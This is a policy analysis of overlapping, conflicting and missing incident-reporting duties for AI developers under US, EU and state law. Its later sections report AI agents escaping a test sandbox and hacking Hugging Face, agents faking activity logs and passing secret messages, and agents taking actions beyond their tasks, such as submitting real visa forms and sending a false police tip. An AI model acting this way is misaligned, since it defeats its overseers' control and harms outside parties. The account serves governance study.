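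Under the DHS definition, the original example involves no duplication, because only the Form 8-K goes to a federal agency. Congress had asked the department only about federal duties. However, a second federal report may soon be due. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, sent its final rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists information technology among the 16 sectors the rule would cover, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting substantial incidents.

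If the rule covers the developer, the CISA report and the Form 8-K would be duplicates under the DHS definition. They would not be under the strict test, because shareholders want to know what the leak may cost, while CISA wants technical details to help it recognise a wider campaign and warn other targets. The strict test comes closer to being met if the developer also does classified defence work. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. CISA and the department would probably both ask how the intruder got in and what he took, so much of the second report would repeat the first.

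The laws written for AI add few reporting duties in this example. A leak of logs is not one of California's four types of critical safety incident. In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, though that category seems meant for attacks on the model itself.

The AI laws duplicate one another much more than they duplicate the older duties. If a model deceives its developer in February 2027 in the way the three state laws describe, the developer must send nearly the same account to Cal OES in California, to the Department of Financial Services in New York and to two agencies in Illinois. The reports to Cal OES and Illinois's emergency agency are the clearest duplicates. The report to Illinois's Attorney General serves a different purpose, enforcement.

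### The federal inventories

Congress expected CIRCIA to add to an already crowded set of rules, so the same law created a Cyber Incident Reporting Council to examine the overlap. The council took input from the leaders of 33 departments and agencies and from dozens of companies and associations. DHS published the results in September 2023. According to Simon and colleagues' summary, the council found 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed or were amending.

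The council also found that reporting deadlines range from one hour to 60 days. Some start when a company discovers an incident, others when it should reasonably have known about it, and others only when it decides that the incident is reportable. One agency runs a web portal while another takes reports by post, fax or telephone, and the vast majority do not accept another agency's form.

No company is subject to all 45 rules. Eight belong to the Transportation Security Administration, which has separate requirements for airports, passenger railways, gas pipelines and so on. Eight agencies have reporting rules for finance, but several of them supervise different kinds of firm. The council's comparison also suggests that many pairs of rules would fail the strict test. Privacy regulators mostly ask what information leaked and who is at risk from it, while security agencies ask about the attacker's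 methods and the effect on operations. A company can find it tiresome to report to both, but the two reports mostly contain different information.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has since compiled a longer list of cybersecurity regulations from keyword searches, the DHS inventory and public comments. MLex's *US GAO says multiple sectors subject to potentially duplicative cybersecurity rules* (2026) reports that 80 of the 117 regulations contain the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. These kinds are very broad. Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* lists three: 48 regulations require incident reports, 52 require security plans or technical information, and 25 require audits or assessments. A confidential call to a pipeline regulator and a public filing for shareholders would both count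 as incident reports.

GAO therefore claims only that the overlap *may* lead to duplication. The difference between 45 and 48 also does not show that the number of incident-reporting duties has grown, because DHS and GAO compiled their lists differently. GAO also notes that DHS acknowledged that its proposed CIRCIA rule might duplicate one or more of 15 existing financial-sector rules.

This work has produced little so far. GAO found that the forum in which federal regulators discuss cybersecurity had been dormant since late 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and that DHS had produced no evidence that it was carrying out the council's recommendations.

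### What repeated reporting costs

The European Commission has estimated the cost of repeated reporting to support its plan for a single reporting portal. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) assumes that reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time, which comes to about €440 at €36.50 an hour. The Commission estimates that at least 160,000 organisations have duties under more than one of the laws the portal would cover, and that each suffers 1.18 incidents a year, or 188,800 in total. It then assumes that the portal would halve the cost. Because companies report far fewer incidents than this, it also ran the calculation on the 1,340 reports that ENISA's database recorded for 2024.

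| | If organisations reported every estimated incident | On the reports recorded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 188,800 | 1,340 |
| Annual cost at €440 each | €83.1 million | €589,600 |
| Annual saving if a portal halves the cost | €41.5 million | €294,800 |

The higher saving is about 140 times the lower one. The Commission attributes the difference to under-reporting, which surely explains some of it. But the figure of 1.18 comes from a survey by Cloudflare, which sells security services. NIS2 requires reports only of *significant* incidents, and many of those in the survey were presumably too minor to report. The Commission still used the higher figure when it presented the plan to member states, and called it conservative.

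The assumption that costs would halve is weaker still. It rests on another survey, by the European Cyber Security Organisation, in which 82% of respondents had to notify more than one authority about an incident and 21% had to notify five. The Commission reasons that a company that files one report instead of two saves half the effort. But its 12-hour figure includes collecting the facts and working out whether the incident is reportable and under which laws. The portal would leave the duties unchanged, so it would mainly save the time spent filling in and submitting forms.

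Nobody seems to have good data on the cost of a single report. Small and medium-sized firms gave the Commission estimates of €500 to €35,000, depending on the incident and the firm. The businesses and other groups that the Commission consulted at a meeting in October 2025 could not give a figure.

Even the higher estimate is only about €260 a year for each organisation. In the example of the leaked logs, the 11 duplicate notices would take 132 staff hours at the Commission's rate and cost about €4,800. That is probably an overestimate, since a lawyer who has written one state notice can adapt it for the next. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but it would be a bigger problem if the work fell to the engineers who were trying to shut the intruder out.

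There is little evidence on the more important question of whether duplicate reporting slows the response to an attack. The European Commission told member states in December 2025 that companies concentrate on their reporting obligations instead of on mitigating incidents. Its staff document supports this claim mainly with concerns that industry representatives raised at the October meeting. In the United States, companies complained to the council that uncoordinated contact from federal agencies wasted their time during an incident. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), which summarizes discussions with industry, reports that some participants described redundant work.

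These people know how their companies handle incidents, but they would also benefit from lighter duties. Neither the Commission nor the American inventories compare how long similar attacks took to contain at companies with one reporting duty and at companies with several, which would be a proper test of the claim. The claim is most plausible for small firms, where, as the Commission notes, the incident response team usually has to write the reports as well. Large developers have lawyers to write the reports, but the lawyers still have to get the facts from the engineers.

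### The case for a second recipient

Some scholars of public administration think a certain amount of duplication is worthwhile. The classic statement of this view is political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes its central claim, which Landau took from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts because each added part multiplies reliability but only adds to the cost. Jonathan Bendor later used the example of a car with independent brake circuits, which Farnam Street reproduces. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand.

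In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also argued that an organisation with no redundancy cannot detect its own mistakes. If one office receives all reports of a certain kind and misjudges one, no other office can notice the error.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe redundancy as insurance against the failure of a single agency. In their hypothetical example, the federal bureau responsible for offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, but a Coast Guard inspection of the rig finds the problem. They add that overlap may make agencies harder to capture, because an industry has to lobby several of them instead of one. They also give the opposing view that overlap is wasteful and lets agencies abdicate responsibility, and concede that good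 redundancy is hard to tell from bad.

The benefit of duplicate incident reports depends on whether the recipients fail independently. Bendor's arithmetic requires this independence. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA technical paper, explains that if one cause can disable every part at once, redundancy cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of that cause. In Freeman and Rossi's example, the Coast Guard inspects the rig itself, but an office that receives an incident report usually knows only what the company has told it. A company that misunderstands an incident, or leaves out the important fact, therefore misleads every recipient.

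A simple model shows how much extra offices help. If *c* is the chance that the company's report is too poor to act on, and *p* is the chance that any one office ignores a good report, then the chance that nobody acts with *n* offices is *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*. If *c* is 10% and *p* is 20%, nobody acts 28% of the time with one office, 13.6% with two, and 10.7% with three. With twelve offices the figure is still about 10%, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the report is too poor to act on.

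A second office helps more when offices are unreliable. If *p* is 50%, failures fall from 55% with one office to 32.5% with two and about 21% with three. This matters for the state AI laws because the offices that receive the reports are new to the subject. A disaster agency may not at first recognise why a model that conceals its activity from its developer is alarming, but a financial regulator might. However, the three states' shared definitions are also a common cause of failure, because an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three, and no office receives a report.

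The model also assumes that an office works just as hard when others receive the same report. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier studies for taking agencies' behaviour as given, and models agencies that choose their own level of effort. Officials who expect a colleague elsewhere to handle a report may ignore it. Suppose every report is adequate and an office ignores 20% of them when it is the only recipient. If adding a second office makes each ignore half, both will ignore the same report 25% of the time, and the government would have done better with one. The second office helps only if each ignores fewer than about 45%. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that abdication is the most common result of giving two agencies the same job.

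Diversity among the recipients reduces both problems. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a law review article on cases that both government agencies and private parties can bring, concludes that redundancy can correct errors if the enforcers are diverse and the arrangement suits its setting. An investor regulator and a privacy regulator ask different questions and are unlikely to overlook the same things. If a company tells one that the leak affected 200,000 people and assures the other that it was minor, officials who compare the two reports can see that something is wrong. But these reports have different purposes, so the strict test already counts them as separate. The redundancy argument is much weaker for the 11 repeated notices to attorneys general, because it supports having several officials read about the leak, and they could all read the same notice.

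## Contradiction: when obeying one rule defeats another

Duplicate reports take up a company's time, whereas contradictory duties can force it to break one law to obey another. This is rare. Companies and their lawyers also speak of "conflict" when they can obey both rules but dislike the consequences, so it helps to separate three problems. In a strict conflict, the company cannot obey both rules, as when one law requires an announcement by Friday and another forbids it until the following week. In a conflict of purpose, the company can obey both, but obeying one undermines the aim of the other. A public filing might, for example, warn an intruder whom the police are still tracking. In a conflict of incentive, one rule discourages candour under the other. For example, an engineer's frank account of a failure may be very useful to a safety agency, but the company may hesitate to provide it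 because it would be even more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

Resolving a strict conflict requires an exception in one of the laws. A conflict of purpose may need only a delay or a confidential channel, while a conflict of incentive needs a limit on how officials and courts may use a report.

### Strict conflict

Telecommunications offers a clear example. When the SEC adopted Item 1.05 in July 2023, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already had a rule on breaches of customers' calling records. The rule required a carrier to notify the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days (Gibson Dunn, 2023). It then barred the carrier from telling customers or the public until seven full business days after that notice, so that investigators could work undisturbed.

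If a publicly traded carrier confirmed a breach on a Monday, told the FBI and the Secret Service the same day, and decided that the breach was material to investors, its Form 8-K would have been due on Friday. But the FCC's rule prohibited any announcement before Thursday of the following week. The carrier could not lawfully avoid the conflict by delaying its decision on materiality.

The SEC wrote an exception to address this problem. JD Supra explains that Item 1.05(d) lets a carrier delay its Form 8-K for up to the seven business days set in the FCC's rule. The FCC later rewrote that rule and dropped the ban on disclosure. According to Byte Back, the new version requires carriers to notify the FCC as well as the FBI and the Secret Service, again within seven business days.

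Different deadlines alone cannot create a strict conflict, because a company can meet them all by meeting the earliest. A strict conflict arises only if one of the laws also forbids something, such as disclosing an incident before a certain date. None of the main duties on frontier developers appears to do this. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, but those exemptions restrict officials, not the company, so a developer can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES in confidence and announce it to investors the same day.

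Two strict conflicts are possible in theory. In the first, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect the investigation, but the system may need immediate repair to be safe. The provider can usually notify the authorities and then make the repair, and the duty should have little practical effect before December 2027.

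The other possible contradiction concerns preserving evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that legislators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. If California ordered a developer to keep all chat logs connected with an incident, and a user in France asked it to delete his logs, the developer could not rely on that exception, though it might be able to use a separate one for data needed in legal claims. None of the three state reporting laws currently requires developers to keep such logs, and a drafter could avoid the problem by letting developers remove users' identities from them.

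### Publicity against secrecy

Securities disclosure of an ongoing attack is the best example of a conflict of purpose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* argues that companies should generally keep an incident quiet until they have contained it and closed the attacker's way in. It points out that Item 1.05 is unusual among incident-reporting rules because reports filed under it soon become public.

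An intruder may still be inside a public AI company's network when the directors decide that the attack is material. The security team may want to watch him for another two weeks to find every account he controls. But if the company files a Form 8-K four business days after the directors' decision, he would learn from it that the company knows about him. He could then delete the evidence, or copy as much as possible before the engineers lock him out. The company can file the form and still help the police, but filing makes that help less useful.

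The rule reduces this problem by letting a company withhold technical details that would impede its response and ask the government for a delay. Withholding details is enough when only the details are dangerous to disclose, but not when the company needs to hide that it has detected the intruder, because even a vague filing would reveal that.

The Department of Justice (2023) explained how the delay works in guidelines issued that December:

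1. The company contacts the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as CISA or the Secret Service. The FBI has an online form for these requests. The Attorney General must act within four business days of the company's decision on materiality, so the department advises companies to make contact well before they reach it.
2. The company explains why disclosure would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The department expects few grounds to qualify: the attackers used a technique with no well-known defence, the affected system holds sensitive government information, or publicity would undermine repairs to a critical system. A government agency can also propose a delay, with the company's agreement, to protect a confidential source or a planned arrest.
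3. The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and passes the request to the department with an assessment.
4. The department decides. It may allow the company to withhold everything or only some facts, such as the nature of the attack but not its date.
5. If the department agrees, it notifies the SEC in writing, and the company may file up to 30 days after the original due date. The department can grant another 30 days if the risk continues, and a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances, on national security grounds only. Beyond those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC.

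A company that requests a delay must still file by the fourth business day unless the Attorney General has granted the request by then. The department's test is whether the disclosure would be dangerous, so even a catastrophic attack does not qualify if announcing it would put nobody at further risk.

Lawyers at first doubted that companies could use the procedure. According to Ervine (2024), in *Cybersecurity*, Matthew Olsen, then the Justice Department official in charge of these decisions, said the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions". He gave no figures. Two companies have described their delays in public filings.

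AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, according to its filing (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2024). The logs covered calls and texts by nearly all its wireless customers over about six months of 2022. The Justice Department approved delays in disclosure on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after it heard of the claim. By then, the company understood that the authorities had caught at least one person. The filing said that AT&T *would* notify its customers, so many of them had presumably heard nothing for twelve weeks. The logs contained no names, though AT&T acknowledged that free online tools can often match a name to a telephone number.

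F5, which makes networking and security software, discovered an intrusion on 9 August 2025. The department approved a delay on 12 September, according to the company's filing (F5 (2025)), and F5 disclosed the attack on 15 October. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* reports that the attackers had taken some source code for F5's main product and information about vulnerabilities the company was still fixing. F5 released a series of updates when it announced the breach. An announcement in August could have encouraged other attackers to look for the same flaws before customers had a fix, although CyberScoop attributes the delay to law enforcement considerations.

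These cases show that the procedure works for large companies with access to federal investigators. They don't show how many requests the department refuses, or whether any company has been harmed because it had to file on time. Filing on time could therefore tip off an intruder in principle, but the size of that danger is unknown.

American banks would rather remove the public duty altogether. Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, reports that the groups opposing Item 1.05 also want Congress to keep a law on sharing threat information confidentially. They object to telling the public, not the government. The argument is becoming more relevant to AI developers because Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Item 1.05 will apply to it once its shares trade publicly.

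### Clocks that start at different moments

The GDPR's deadline runs from awareness of a breach and the SEC's from the decision that the breach is material, so a company can miss the first deadline before the second period begins. Suppose a publicly traded developer has to notify the Irish authority of a breach by 8 April 2027, and its directors decide on 19 April that the breach is material, so the Form 8-K is due on 23 April. If the company waits to finish a single investigation and sends both reports on 22 April, the SEC report is a day early but the Irish one is two weeks late.

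This is inconvenient, but the company can still obey both laws by reporting to Dublin first. An early report elsewhere doesn't trigger the SEC's deadline. Gerding (2023), then head of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, confirmed that a company may alert government bodies and similar companies immediately after discovering an incident. The company must not use such an alert as a reason to delay deciding whether the incident is material.

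However, the early Irish notification would create a dated record of how many people the breach affected and what the likely consequences were. A lawyer for investors could then ask why the company knew this on 8 April but took until 19 April to decide that shareholders should know too. The company can meet both deadlines, but having both gives it a reason to say as little as possible in the first report.

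F5's experience suggests that this worry has some basis. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors, says it is examining when F5 decided that the attack was material and whether the company told investors in time. Glancy Law's *F5, Inc* advertises a securities action covering 28 October 2024 to 27 October 2025, which includes the entire authorised delay. Both firms are looking for clients, so their pages are not evidence that F5 did anything wrong. But they illustrate that the Justice Department's permission to delay a filing does not settle whether the company judged materiality promptly enough.

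The proposed CIRCIA rule would add an earlier deadline. According to National Law Review, companies would have to report a ransom payment to CISA within 24 hours, whether or not the directors had decided that the attack was material.

Nearly all these deadlines start running when the company knows or believes something, so they don't penalise a company merely for being slow to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, but where a reporting duty applies, it also makes the deadline start sooner.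 A shorter deadline won't make companies look for incidents, so legislators who want them to do so need a separate duty to monitor.

### When a report becomes evidence

The conflict between candour and liability is the most important one for AI developers. Suppose a large developer promises in its published safety framework to keep its monitoring tools working. In January, an engineer warns by email that one of them has failed, and a manager postpones the repair. In March, a model exploits the failure to hide its activity, in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A candid report to Cal OES would describe the failed tool, the warning and the manager's decision, because other developers could learn the most from those facts.

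The same facts could expose the company to several kinds of legal action. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation on developers that breach their own frameworks, as CalMatters notes, so the report would help prove a second violation of the same Act. Cal OES may pass the report to federal agencies, and if the company is publicly traded, the SEC might ask why it didn't tell investors about the episode. If the model had injured someone, the victim's lawyer would want to use the report to show that the company knew about the fault. More generally, Hoefer says that a report useful for preventing the next incident may be equally valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor.

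The company can protect itself without lying. SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement of what happened, so the company can report that a model hid its activity and leave out the January email. Its lawyers can direct the detailed investigation and claim legal privilege over the results. Cal OES then receives a report that probably meets the letter of the law but contains little that anyone could learn from. Federal guidance published in October 2026 recommends much more, including root-cause analysis and after-action reports, but it is voluntary.

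So far, this is a prediction about how companies will behave. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI incident report is admissible against the company that filed it, and the New York and Illinois duties have not yet begun. But lawyers will advise clients based on what a court might do, so the effect on candour could begin before the first case.

### How other systems protect reports

Reporting laws can protect a company from public scrutiny, from regulators and from plaintiffs, but a law may offer one of these protections without the others. SB 53 mainly protects against public scrutiny, by exempting reports from public records requests. That exemption is not a rule of evidence, so a plaintiff can still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy of the report.

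American cybersecurity law offers more protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law on confidential sharing that the banks want to keep, covers companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as the address a piece of malware contacts. Nobody can sue a company for sharing these signs in the way the Act prescribes, and regulators cannot use the shared information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 and has since depended on temporary extensions. It would not help the developer in the example, because a failed monitoring tool and a manager's decision are not signs of an attack.

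CIRCIA includes stronger protection for its mandatory reports. Courts may not admit the reports as evidence, and regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained only from them. The limit on enforcement does not apply to a regulator that lets companies report to CISA instead, so a company that files one report for both may lose some of its protection.

Aviation goes furthest in protecting people who report. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the people who read the reports are not the ones who punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares its findings. The FAA may not use a report for enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can also avoid the penalty by reporting within ten days, if the FAA has not found a violation against the pilot in the previous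 five years.

| System | Can the public request the report? | Can a regulator use it for enforcement? | Can a plaintiff use it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | The Act does not prevent it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No | Not over lawful activities | The Act blocks lawsuits over the sharing itself |
| CIRCIA | No | Not if the report is the only source, with one exception | No |
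| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Only without names | No, except for accidents and crimes | Difficult, because NASA removes the names |

The AI Incident Database attributes much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents. That supports collecting reports, but it doesn't prove that immunity made people file them. The analogy with AI companies is also imperfect. A pilot mainly fears losing his licence, which the FAA controls and can promise not to take. A company also fears lawsuits, a falling share price and embarrassment, and no single agency can protect it from all of these.

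India has leaned towards the aviation model. In January 2025, a government subcommittee on AI governance guidelines proposed a national database of AI incidents and said it should not begin as a tool for penalising those who report. The proposal separates learning from punishment more clearly than California does. But it was not a statute, so it would not stop a court or another regulator from asking for a report.

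Such promises are common outside the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that only 22% of the AI provisions they catalogued were in binding law, and that reporting duties tend to use channels borrowed from other kinds of regulation. A company may therefore be reporting to an office that already supervises it for another purpose, and it would have good reason to doubt that officials will disregard the report in that other work.

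### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would protect developers that report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a paper, led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, that proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that banks have asked for something similar in securities law, with explicit protection for what companies disclose about cyber incidents if the SEC keeps Item 1.05. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers who test AI models.

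A safe harbour is still needed when reporting is mandatory, because a law can compel a report much more easily than it can compel candour. Officials can check that a form arrived on time, but they can rarely tell that it omits an email they have never heard of. Voluntary reports of near misses depend even more on goodwill, because a company that fears the consequences can stay silent.

The main objection is that a safe harbour may shield negligence. If reporting the March incident gave the developer immunity for it, the company could ignore a warning in January, and the people hurt in March would lose their claim. The company would also have less reason to repair its tools. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, treats liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the other obligations. Bommasani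 and colleagues also expect incident reports to help existing regulators deal with the risks the reports uncover, which would be difficult if regulators could never act on what they read.

This objection is convincing against blanket immunity, but much less so against narrower protections. The simplest is CIRCIA's approach, which keeps the report out of court but leaves the underlying facts available. California's Attorney General could not quote the developer's report, but could demand the January email and use it to sue. The victims would keep their claim too. But officials would learn from the report which email to look for, so a cautious company might still leave it out. A legislator could also ban the use of evidence that officials found because of the report, but then officials would have to prove that they found each document independently, and a guilty company could report early to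 make the evidence against it harder to use.

The protection could exclude deliberate or criminal conduct, as it does in aviation. That would prevent the worst abuses, but the January email is a borderline case. The company would say the manager set priorities reasonably, while a prosecutor would call the decision reckless. The protection offers little reassurance to a developer that cannot predict which view will prevail.

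A safe harbour can also depend on the quality of the report. IAPS's summary pairs liability protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The developer would then be protected only if it included the email, and would risk a penalty for hiding it. Officials would still need some way to discover the omission, such as whistleblowers or audits.

Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect, because nobody was hurt and protection deprives no victim of a claim. They may also be just as useful as reports of disasters. A law could give full protection to prompt near-miss reports, but keep only the report itself out of court when someone has been harmed. The law would need to draw this line carefully, because harm may emerge after the report. A developer might report a near miss in good faith in March and learn in June that its model had injured someone. The law could let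 the early report keep its protection without extending that protection to the injury.

IAPS's summary also suggests anonymous reports, which would reduce embarrassment as well as legal risk. But anonymity works less well for frontier AI than for aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so anyone who follows the industry could often guess which one a report describes.

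The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, recommends keeping information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate because they serve different purposes, and a mechanism that mixes them is likely to serve none well. The Forum's members would benefit from a confidential channel, but its argument is consistent with Wei and Heim's finding that systems for both learning and enforcement are rare. A developer could send a short report to the enforcement agency and a protected technical account to a separate body. Very little is known about how much more developers would disclose under this arrangement, which is a good reason to begin with a pilot, as GovAI proposes, and to compare the detail in protected and unprotected reports before making the protection permanent.

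## Gaps: serious incidents that no rule required anyone to report

Duplicate or contradictory duties at least ensure that some official hears about an event, whereas nobody has to report an event that falls into a gap. Gaps arise because legislators write each rule for one kind of harm. Privacy laws apply when someone loses or exposes personal data, and securities laws apply when a loss matters to investors. SB 53 applies, with one exception, when an incident causes death, injury or enormous destruction. Suppose an AI agent ignores its instructions, breaks out of a test and tampers with another company's server, but takes no personal data, costs investors nothing and hurts nobody. None of these laws would require anyone to report the incident, even though each would be working as intended.

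Reporting thresholds can also hide a pattern of small, related incidents. Gomez and colleagues' 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither law requires reports of near misses or lets officials treat an event as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible.

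### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. A briefing paper for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion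 with its own test.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident plainly don't fit, because each requires harm that did not happen. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but the categories for loss of control and for tampering with model weights both require death or bodily injury, and neither is known to have occurred. The third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests harm on the scale that the definition requires.

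An incident in the remaining category, deception of the developer, need not cause harm. In late August, METR, an AI research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

The agents' faked logs look like deception. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI would have two better arguments. It could argue that the agents faked the logs to pass the test, not to hide from their supervisors. It could also argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 requires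 and which is a matter of judgement.

State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The California State Assembly paper for the hearing summarises the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the Act fairly, but in this incident the AI company's own models carried out the hack.

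OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, as GovAI notes, but it isn't clear that the AI Act required it to. Nobody died, and a break-in at a website for sharing models hardly seems like a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but only loosely. OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident two months earlier under the same law, so it may have notified the EU out of caution, after the attack had become public. A vague trigger gives a cautious company a reason to report, but a company that would rather stay silent can argue that the rule doesn't apply. California's trigger is clearer, but it required very little in this case.

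Without a duty to report, outsiders depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. The company let investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The brief report that SB 53 requires would not have answered those questions either. The EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, so GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents as well as wider reporting.

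### What Hugging Face had to report

As the victim, Hugging Face fell under the older laws, and its duties depended on what the agents had accessed. When KQED wrote about the attack, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. If the agents had accessed European users' personal data, Hugging Face would normally have had to notify a data protection authority under the GDPR. US state breach laws were less likely to apply, because a site for sharing models has little reason to collect Social Security numbers or similar information.

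No other reporting duty clearly applied. Hugging Face was privately held, so it did not have to file a Form 8-K. NIS2 might have applied if hosting models and running them for customers counts as cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months after the attack, and the CIRCIA rule was not yet in force. SB 53 binds only frontier developers, and hosting other people's models does not make a company a frontier developer.

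Even if Hugging Face had reported to every possible authority in the first three days, its reports would have lacked the most important fact, because the company recognised that AI agents were attacking it but did not know whose they were. Hugging Face could have told a privacy regulator that users' data was at risk, but only OpenAI could have explained that it had lost control of its models during a test. Neither SB 53 nor the older laws clearly required OpenAI to do so.

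### How long it took to find out

The attack on Hugging Face was the most dramatic of many incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The author's own tally is more than 80, though security vendors benefit from high estimates. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the AI company.

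In one incident, according to Hoefer, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. OpenAI had to tell Australia about a breach. TechRadar lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health benefits, among the systems that agents reached.

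| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected or confirmed it | When the affected party heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | By 21 July | After Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | No date published | By October, up to five months after the first form |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No date published | No date published | 84 days after the breach |
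| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 28 September, 72 days later | Early October, about 11 weeks after the tip |
| Three unnamed companies (Google) | May | About four months later | No date published |

These intervals come from secondary accounts and are not all measured the same way. Only the Philadelphia case clearly separates the time a developer took to notice an incident from the time it took to tell anyone. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and at most a week or two to contact the police.

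Late notice can also cause victims to lose evidence. According to TechRadar, companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left when OpenAI contacted it to save its logs from the day of the breach. On the same assumption, the companies whose systems Google's Gemini model entered in May would have lost their logs by the time Google confirmed what had happened.

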